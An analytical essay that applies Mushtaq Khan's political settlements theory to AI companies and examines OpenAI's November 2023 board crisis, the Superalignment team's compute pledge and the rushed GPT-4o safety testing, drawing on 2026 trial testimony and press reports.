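In competitive clientelism, there are too many factions for leaders to include or suppress them all. Leaders form a coalition just large enough to rule, conceding as little as possible, and the excluded factions try to form one to replace it. This arrangement is poorly suited to enforcing difficult decisions, but it can be fairly peaceful if the losers expect another turn in office. Khan thinks it works better in India than in Bangladesh partly because India's federal government can step in and rerun a state election that has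 gone badly wrong, while Bangladesh has no credible authority above the parties.

Countries with the same form of government can have different types of political settlement. South Korea, Pakistan and Bangladesh all had military rulers, but South Korea's could discipline their supporters, while Bangladesh's came to depend on factions they couldn't control. Similarly, two companies with identical charters may differ in whether their leaders can enforce decisions.

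A country can also move from one type to another, and Khan describes a process of cumulative decline that usually makes enforcement harder. It begins when the excluded factions become strong enough to offer a credible alternative. Members of the ruling coalition can then threaten to leave, and their leaders have to give them more to stay. This weakens the leadership even if nobody leaves. If the leaders can't or won't give more, some members leave and strengthen the outsiders. The next member's threat is then more credible, and the leaders have to offer even more to keep that member.

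So the two distributions aren't independent. A leadership with strong rivals will gradually lose control over its own supporters, even if it controlled them well at the start. Bangladesh in 1975 is Khan's most violent example. Its president, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, tried to replace a crumbling dominant party with a one-party state. Factions in the party conspired with factions in the army and assassinated him.

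Khan's histories make this mechanism plausible, but they don't show how often it occurs. He chose a few places, interpreted each himself and had no separate measure of how strong the factions were.

### People who are hard to discipline

Rulers also need people to produce things and pay for politics, so Khan adds another dimension, the position of productive entrepreneurs. He considers how technologically capable they are and how much holding power they have over the ruling coalition. Their capability is useful, but their holding power can bring drawbacks as well as benefits.

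South Korea and India both subsidised new industries after independence. Subsidies give a firm time to learn, but a government has to be able to withdraw them from firms that aren't learning. South Korea's industrialists were capable but politically weak. They had worked closely with the Japanese during colonial rule, which damaged their standing, and there were few independent political factions for them to join, so the government could subsidise them heavily and still cut them off. In India, many industrialists were less capable, but they had ties to politicians whom the ruling Congress Party needed. Investment there grew quickly in the 1950s and early 1960s, but the government then found it very hard to withdraw subsidies from anyone, and growth slowed.

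The sociologist Vivek Chibber explains India's difficulty differently. Its policy protected firms that sold at home, so one firm's inefficiency did little harm to another's profits. If India had promoted exports, he argues, industrialists would have needed good components from one another and would have supported discipline. Khan replies that Pakistan did subsidise exports in the 1960s and couldn't withdraw those subsidies either. This is a useful counterexample, though one country can't settle the question. Khan also doubts that India's industrialists were numerous or organised enough to stop the government by collectively withholding their support. He thinks it more likely that each was protected by a connection to a faction whose support the party needed.

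Entrepreneurs have less influence over rulers who have their own money. Thailand's Thaksin Shinawatra could finance his party from his business profits, so he didn't depend much on the country's industrialists. Because he could ignore them, the results depended on what he wanted, and he favoured his trading interests and popular redistribution at their expense.

### Small reforms and large ones

A reform can fail even when most people would benefit. In Khan's model, each improvement to the rules provokes some resistance and so reduces stability. The ruling coalition needs a minimum level of stability to survive, so reform has to stop before stability falls that far. If powerful groups oppose the change, reform reaches this limit early. A government facing such opposition may achieve little even if it is as skilled and works as hard as a more successful one.

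Khan generally recommends small steps. When a reform takes little from its opponents, they struggle to stay united. The people who benefit from it become richer and better organised, so the next step meets less resistance. A large reform threatens many groups at once and gives them a reason to unite. If they defeat it, the reformers can end up weaker than when they began. Khan sees something like this in Pakistan's collapse in the late 1960s, which ended with the secession of its eastern half.

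People who favour sudden reform argue that opponents will block every small step, so one decisive fight is better. Khan accepts that this works if the reformers win, but he thinks that in most poor countries they would lose because they would be fighting too many powerful groups at once.

Limiting a reform's scope is different from relaxing its conditions. A government can reduce resistance by letting powerful groups share the benefits of a reform or help run it. This is sometimes harmless, but usually not with industrial subsidies, because the people who helped distribute the money will later defend those who received it. Khan thinks the countries he studied would have done better to support a few industries at a time, so that they could enforce the conditions. An AI company might similarly require thorough testing for one class of model and never waive it. If it instead required testing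 for every model and let product heads approve exceptions, the rule would look stronger but would probably be much harder to tighten later.

### Does a settlement have to be an agreement?

Tim Kelsall, another scholar of development, objects that people normally use "political settlement" to mean a deal that ends a conflict. He would define it as an agreement among powerful groups that stops the fighting and supports a set of institutions, a distribution of power and an acceptable division of benefits. He suggests that it should last at least five years to count, since otherwise the situation may only be a stalemate. A stalemate can continue for years, but it can also be overturned quickly because the parties never accepted its rules. An agreed settlement should be more robust, since the groups that could wreck it have decided not to.

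Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, replies that an agreement among a country's most powerful groups doesn't explain why they keep to it, since each may try to enjoy the benefits without keeping its promises and nobody above them can make them comply. He calls Kelsall's version a planned order and his own an interactive order, in which stability results from many organisations responding to one another, much as prices result from many separate purchases. Some of those organisations may sign pacts, but the pacts last only if enough of the others find it worthwhile to go along.

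Kelsall and Khan disagree about the English settlement of 1688, which Kelsall uses as a standard example of an agreement. William of Orange invaded with about 15,000 mercenaries, and Parliament then passed a Bill of Rights that limited the monarch. Khan points out that Catholics never agreed to this and fought on, notably in Ireland. Conservative landowners in the House of Lords gave way only at the end, with a Dutch army in the country. Even the winners soon quarrelled and began to change the arrangements.

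Magna Carta had already stated in 1215 that kings should rule with the consent of the barons who paid taxes. It was explicitly an agreement to end a conflict, but the king's side annulled it almost at once. By 1688 merchants and commercially minded landowners had become strong enough to make a similar rule hold. This is probably Khan's best evidence, because the agreement failed when its supporters had little power and a comparable rule succeeded when its supporters were strong. However, many other things changed in those 470 years, and they may also explain the difference.

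The dispute is partly about words, since Khan says he would have no serious disagreement with Kelsall if "agreement" were only shorthand for these complicated interactions. Khan's own definition also has a weakness, because almost any lasting arrangement can qualify as a settlement, including Afghanistan's while foreign troops supported it. We therefore learn rather little from calling something a settlement.

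Kelsall's view is more plausible for a company than for a country, because a dozen executives and directors can meet and make a deal, and courts will enforce parts of it. For the parts courts won't enforce, such as a promised share of computing power, we still need to answer Khan's question of who would lose by keeping the promise and what anyone could do to them if they broke it.

### The theory applied to a company

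Khan wrote about states, and there appears to be no published application of his framework to AI companies, so applying it to them is an interpretation.

At an AI developer, the ruling coalition would consist of the chief executive, allied directors and the heads of the most important units. The lower-level factions would include the product units that earn the revenue and the small groups of researchers who know how to train the best models. Both can do great damage by working slowly or leaving. The researchers can also easily withstand a conflict if competitors are eager to hire them.

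A safety team is also a lower-level faction, but usually a weaker one, because the company can launch products without it. If a rule required the team's approval, the team could hold up a product by not signing. But the rule would give the team little holding power if the chief executive could waive it whenever the delay became inconvenient.

The excluded factions would be rival employers and executives who have lost their positions. An ousted executive may return with new backers or start a competing company. A rival employer can attract the coalition's members without caring who runs the company they leave. Either could set off a cumulative decline in the leadership's ability to enforce its decisions. Once researchers have a credible place to go, the leadership has to offer them more to stay, and that offer may include chips or freedom from safety limits.

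Investors correspond most closely to Khan's entrepreneurs in their role as financiers. Leaders who have to raise money again in six months will find it hard to impose a delay that investors oppose. Leaders whose company has large profits or a rich parent have more freedom. Product units also resemble the entrepreneurs, because they receive scarce resources on the understanding that they will produce something. A chief executive may find it difficult to take chips away from the unit whose revenue funds the rest of the company, even if that unit has broken a safety rule.

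A chief executive whom nobody can easily remove, and whose staff are replaceable, should therefore be able to impose a safety limit. If the same executive depends on forty irreplaceable researchers, the position would be closer to that of a weak dominant party. The executive would set ambitious policies, and the research unit would carry them out selectively. Dual-class shares can protect a founder from removal, but they don't make scarce researchers easier to replace. A chief executive who could lose the job next month may still be able to give orders, but would have less reason to accept a loss now to avoid a disaster in three years.

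Leaders who can impose a limit on a product unit can also override the safety team, and their power to do either does not show which they will want to do. In Khan's theory, secure rulers have a reason to promote growth because they expect to benefit from it later. A secure chief executive might likewise think several years ahead and conclude that the company must release models faster than its competitors.

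### Where the comparison breaks down

Khan developed his four types for countries where much power lies outside the official rules. He contrasts these countries with advanced capitalist ones, where property owners are strong enough for the state to enforce their rights reliably. AI companies mostly operate in advanced capitalist countries. If a board dismisses its chief executive under valid rules, that person can't use force to stay in office. Formal rights such as votes and contracts therefore matter much more in a company than in Khan's account of Pakistan or Bangladesh.

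Political settlements theory is likely to be more useful for disputes inside an AI developer than for fights over ownership, because courts settle who owns the shares and who holds the office but rarely settle whether a research unit gave the safety team two weeks or two days for testing. Formal authority may be clear while the ability to get things done remains in dispute. Khan notes that even in advanced countries, owners can show their displeasure by slowing or withdrawing investment. Investors in an AI developer can do the same without breaking any rule.

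Leaving a company is also far easier than leaving a country. A political faction that abandons its government normally stays in the country and tries to take over, while a researcher who resigns may be working for someone else a month later, with no wish to return. This could make cumulative decline faster in a company, because people can leave without defeating anyone. Loyalty to colleagues slows the process, as does the prospect of forfeiting shares by leaving early.

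Violence is central to Khan's theory because a failed settlement can end in civil war, and fear of this gives even bitter enemies a reason to compromise. Disputes between safety teams and product units don't involve violence. A company that fails loses its staff or its funding, but most of the people involved find other jobs, so they may take a dispute further than politicians would. Outsiders harmed by a bad release are not part of the coalition, so they have no holding power within it.

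Explaining a product unit's win by its greater holding power is also circular if the win is the only evidence of that power. Khan does not claim to predict who will win. He starts from how factions have been organised and how earlier conflicts ended. An explanation of a company dispute needs similar evidence from before the decision, such as how much revenue the unit earned, whether its staff had other offers and who could remove the chief executive.

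## OpenAI, November 2023: a board that could not enforce its decision

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't keep the company running without him.

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several people who had taken part in the dismissal testified under oath at the jury trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Their testimony is better evidence than anonymous leaks because opposing lawyers could question them. But the lawsuit was about OpenAI's nonprofit status, so the lawyers asked about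 the dismissal only where it helped their side. Musk also owns a competitor, xAI.

### The right to dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Altman said in his May 2023 *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that the subsidiary had to serve the nonprofit's mission, that independent directors held no shares, and that binding commitments capped the profits of investors and employees. The mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, for everyone's benefit. Every director had a legal duty to further that mission, according to the copy of his testimony in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*.

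David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board chooses and evaluates the chief executive and may fire one who isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but on this point he was describing ordinary practice.

The board had six members in November 2023: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The independent directors had only half the votes, so they needed Sutskever's vote to form a majority.

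Sutskever gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial, in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it wasn't feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. Sutskever said in the deposition that even "planning" was the wrong word, but RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported that he later told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence. On either account, a director who wanted the chief executive gone waited for months because he expected to lose the vote, and outsiders saw no dispute.

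### The disputes over safety review

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. Both companies offered products based on OpenAI's models, so either could release something the committee hadn't assessed.

In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

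Microsoft also deployed GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the committee had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, raised this at the trial, testifying that the model didn't pose a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the technology was becoming more powerful. Because Microsoft had made the release, the directors complained that Altman hadn't told them about it.

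The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, was about whether the committee had to review it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the committee. When lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Sutskever made what appears to be the same accusation in a memo to the independent directors, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati. He was repeating what Murati had told him, which he believed. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

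Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked Schizer to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice noted that Schizer's job was to give an opinion on what the facts would mean if Molo proved them. His answer is therefore not evidence that Altman skipped a review.

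It is also unclear how much a review would have revealed. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the committee's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

The board also had trouble learning about releases that didn't involve this committee. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 because nobody had told the directors about it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason for caution about her testimony. But McCauley described the board's position similarly. She testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors and worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023, she and her colleagues doubted that they could trust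 what Altman told them.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over releases but too rarely learned the facts they needed to use it. They could have demanded more reports, but Altman would have supplied many of them. The case for dismissal developed when the directors instead asked the executives who worked for him.

### A case built in secret

Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. Murati had also expressed doubts about Altman to board members. After some discussion, one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The screenshots in it came mostly or entirely from Murati. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.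 He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman.

Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't send the memo to Altman. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

Secrecy probably helped the directors win the vote, but it also kept them from checking their evidence. The memo suggested several people the board might talk to. Sutskever testified that he hadn't discussed contacting them with any of the other directors and didn't know whether anyone had done so. He had also repeated a claim that an earlier employer had essentially fired Brockman. He hadn't asked Brockman about it because it "didn't occur" to him. He called the whole process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

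The directors also had no chance to find out how employees would react. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

### Five days in November

The board voted on Thursday 16 November and announced the decision the next day. It made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company within hours. In the announcement, the board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the directors but gave no examples.

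The board put Murati in charge and expected her to carry out its decision to remove Altman. She had supplied much of the evidence against him, but she didn't want him to go. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her testimony that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

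At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think the situation was that extreme.

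McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup". She didn't claim to have heard any of the calls herself.

Over the weekend, according to Sutskever, the directors spoke with the leaders of rival developer Anthropic, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

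On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed the letter, according to press reports.

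Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever told the court he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return.

### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

By Monday the main groups' holding power, in Khan's sense, was roughly as follows:

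| Group | What it could do | What a long conflict would cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining directors | Keep Altman out of office, appoint someone else and refuse to resign | The company through which they were meant to pursue the mission |
| Staff | Leave together, with the knowledge needed to build and run the models | Their OpenAI shares and a planned chance to sell some of them |
| Microsoft | Hire Altman and the staff and supply them with computing power | Much of the value of its investment in OpenAI |
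| Altman and Brockman | Join Microsoft or start a competitor | The company they had helped to found |

The planned share sale gave employees a reason to act quickly. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that, according to press reports, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and reinstating Altman was the most obvious way to rescue it. An employee might want him back without having any opinion about his honesty. The letter does not show how many people signed for this reason and how many signed out of loyalty or anger at the lack of an explanation.

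Microsoft's offer meant that a whole team could move together to the company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power. Otherwise, employees who resigned would have had to look for other jobs, probably apart from their colleagues. Those who accepted the offer would still have risked losing their shares, but they would have risked far less disruption to their work.

Employees could see from the letter how many of their colleagues were prepared to leave. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a good job and changes little, but the seven-hundredth person to sign a letter takes hardly any risk. Each signature also weakened the directors' position, because a new chief executive would have had fewer people to manage. Khan's cumulative decline works this way, though in his histories it usually takes years.

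The directors had no comparable source of money or staff. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, and Altman had told the Senate that Microsoft's investment provided capital and supercomputing. Anthropic was the only alternative the directors are known to have explored for the company as a whole. They appointed Shear as chief executive, but they couldn't hire several hundred people who knew how OpenAI's models worked.

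Suppose the directors valued Altman's removal at 1 and the company's collapse at −4. If p was the probability that employees would actually leave, holding out was worthwhile only if 1 − p was greater than 4p, so p had to be below 20 per cent. The directors would have found it hard to believe p was that low when more than 90 per cent of the staff were threatening to go.

Toner's remark about the mission, if Sutskever remembered it correctly, bears on the size of that loss. If the directors could accept the company's destruction, the threat to destroy it would put much less pressure on them. If collapse counted as a loss of only 1, for example, they could hold out at any p below 50 per cent. But Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, who could then have built the same models at a company over which OpenAI's nonprofit board had no authority. Sacrificing OpenAI might therefore not have made AI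 any safer.

The employees never had to carry out their threat to resign. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and some would surely have changed their minds when they saw the contract Microsoft was offering. The directors gave in because of the resignations they expected, and they might have overestimated how many there would be.

Incompetence is another possible explanation. A board that had checked its evidence, warned Microsoft and given employees specific reasons might have kept some of the executives on its side. Murati in particular had asked for reasons. By saying so little, the directors also lost much of their legitimacy, which weakened their ability to enforce the decision. But explaining it better wouldn't have given them another source of computing power or guaranteed the share sale. Their mistakes probably made the defeat faster and more complete, but any dismissal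 would have been dangerous because they depended on Microsoft and the staff.

On 16 November, before the vote, the directors could have known about most of what gave the staff power: Microsoft's money, the planned share sale and the demand for experienced researchers. The staff's victory is therefore not the only evidence of that power. Their unity was much harder to foresee, and Sutskever misjudged it after years of working with them.

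Under OpenAI's ownership structure, investors couldn't vote out the directors, which is the usual way to remove a board. The independent directors held no shares, so they had no money to gain by backing down. But the structure didn't stop the largest investor from hiring OpenAI's staff.

The directors obtained some concessions in return for giving in. Altman and Brockman initially stayed off the new board, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became its chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined it. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In August 2024 the board added Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

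### Altman's account, the review and the verdict

Altman gave a different account on the witness stand, where he described "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" and a big difference of opinion. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings and said he hadn't been trying to deceive the directors. He also rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

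His account is compatible with much of the evidence. A chief executive might misunderstand or misremember a committee's decision and so tell the board that the committee had approved three changes. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge about GPT-4 Turbo. He said that such knowledge should prompt further investigation, but that he had learned nothing that changed his view. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the whole list of complaints, since Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all described a problem with candour. But their accounts weren't independent, because Murati had supplied evidence that the others used.

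The witnesses also had interests in the matter. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, so criticizing Altman didn't obviously benefit him.

OpenAI also relied on an investigation conducted shortly after the events by the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers hired after forming a special committee. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him, and they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI published no full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached these conclusions, but Sutskever's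 testimony supports the criticism of the process.

Kolter testified that in his experience OpenAI did not put profit first, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board nine months after the dismissal, so he could not describe the events of 2023.

The trial settled none of this because, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury did not rule on the merits. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). They found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, more than three years before he sued, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.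 Musk said he would appeal.

Musk's claims against Altman were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury didn't have to decide whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review, so even a verdict on the merits wouldn't have shown whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

### Was it a dispute about safety?

People often describe these events as a fight between safety and commerce that the safety side lost, and some evidence supports this. Several of the board's complaints concerned safety review. McCauley testified about growing doubts that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. The people who defeated the board included a large investor and employees who were about to sell shares.

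Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the board's decision to fire Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati said she was worried about Altman telling people opposite things, undermining her and setting executives against one another. Her complaints were about management and could apply to the head of any company. The board also objected that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, which he said brought him no benefit. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

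The alliances don't fit a simple division between safety staff and product units either. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, so most of the safety staff must have signed it. Sutskever, who also signed, was then a leader of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. He had also supported removing Toner from the board, at least at one point. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

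There is also no sign that the board was trying to impose a safety limit in November 2023. Neither the directors' testimony nor the parts of Sutskever's memo that lawyers discussed mention Altman refusing an order to delay a model. In that respect, the episode differs from a dispute in which a safety team wants more testing and a product unit wants to launch.

The dispute was more accurately about whether the board could supervise the chief executive. Safety was one of the main things the directors were supposed to supervise, and they couldn't stop an unreviewed release that nobody told them about. If Altman had misled them about safety reviews, they had good reason to act even though no known harm had resulted. If he had only been careless or misunderstood, they could have asked for better reporting and watched him more closely.

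## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: computing power and testing time

Most of the known disputes between OpenAI's safety staff and its leaders in these years were about practical matters rather than who should be chief executive. One team wanted chips for its experiments, and others wanted more days to test a model. The executives who set budgets and launch dates could refuse both requests without disagreeing with the safety staff about the risks.

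### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Developers train models partly by having people judge the models' answers, which stops working once people can't tell which answers are good. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of computing power.

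OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announces the Superalignment team and words its promise of computing power in two ways. The opening commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage promises a fifth of the computing power "secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligent systems. The company called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

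Readers could disagree about how much computing power this was. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work in the first year and that capacity then doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Alignment research would get 300 units if the pledge meant a fifth of everything, 80 if it meant a fifth of the original capacity in each year, and only 20 if it meant a fifth of one year's original capacity spread over all four years. Leike seems to have thought the promise was generous, writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

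The team received far less computing power than it expected. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got anything close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had a share of the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

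One of these people said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. The team lasted about ten months, and at an even pace it would have received roughly 4 per cent of the computing power on which the pledge was based. A total well below 20 per cent therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But if the company meant to catch up later, it could have told the team when it refused the requests.

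The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, never came back to work, and sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its computing budget. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since a team already short of chips would have struggled more without its best-connected advocate, even if nobody was punishing it for his vote.

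Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a series of posts on 17 May 2024, the week Sutskever's departure became public. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted him as saying that he had long disagreed with the leadership about "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*.

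OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a separate team called AGI Readiness, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams were to close, according to the Mendocino Voice. But the reports from May 2024 are better evidence of when Superalignment closed because journalists wrote them at the time. Campbell could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

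Altman and Brockman replied to Leike the day after his posts, thanking him and saying that OpenAI's safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development rather than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. If the best way to learn about future systems is to study current ones closely, this is a reasonable research judgement and would justify moving some chips away from Superalignment. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI had publicly chosen the opposite approach ten months earlier. Altman and Brockman also said it would be "ok" if safety requirements delayed releases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 because of what hackers might do with it.

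In a July 2024 letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz), five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman described the promise as at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to LatestLY.

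In its original announcement, OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman. But it described Superalignment's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, and both of the announcement's wordings tied the computing power to superintelligence. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could keep the promise by counting routine safety tests of its next product towards the 20 per cent, without giving any more computing power to the research it had announced.

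The team's main threats were to resign and to say why in public. OpenAI's exit agreements made this expensive by letting the company take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that the company had never used it. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former governance researcher's estimate that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

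The departures led OpenAI to make some concessions, though too late for the team. OpenAI told the senators it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements. It also set up a new safety committee, which Altman was to lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Within months, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board.

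### Testing GPT-4o before Google's conference

Four days before Leike's posts, OpenAI had launched GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text. The model was the company's first major opportunity to use its new preparedness tests. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, testers completed these evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

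Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, gave a different figure. One of their sources said safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The two figures probably describe overlapping work, since a representative of the preparedness team confirmed that its evaluations took one week, and the nine days seem to cover all the safety assessments. This is an inference, because neither report gives start and end dates.

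Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, according to the same source. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date couldn't change. OpenAI's leaders had scheduled GPT-4o's launch for 13 May to draw attention away from Google, which was to present its own AI features at its annual developer conference the next day. OpenAI denied that a competitor had determined the date and said that only its own safety and readiness processes had.

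The unnamed preparedness representative described a better-organised effort. He had realised in April that time would be short and had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

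The plan made it much easier for the safety team to reject the final version, because the leaders could accept a bad result and still hold the event. Otherwise, they would have had to ignore the tests or miss the date. But the plan helped only with problems that testers found before the launch, and Kahn and colleagues reported that the safety testing was not entirely finished or verified by then. The preliminary assessment was that the model was safe.

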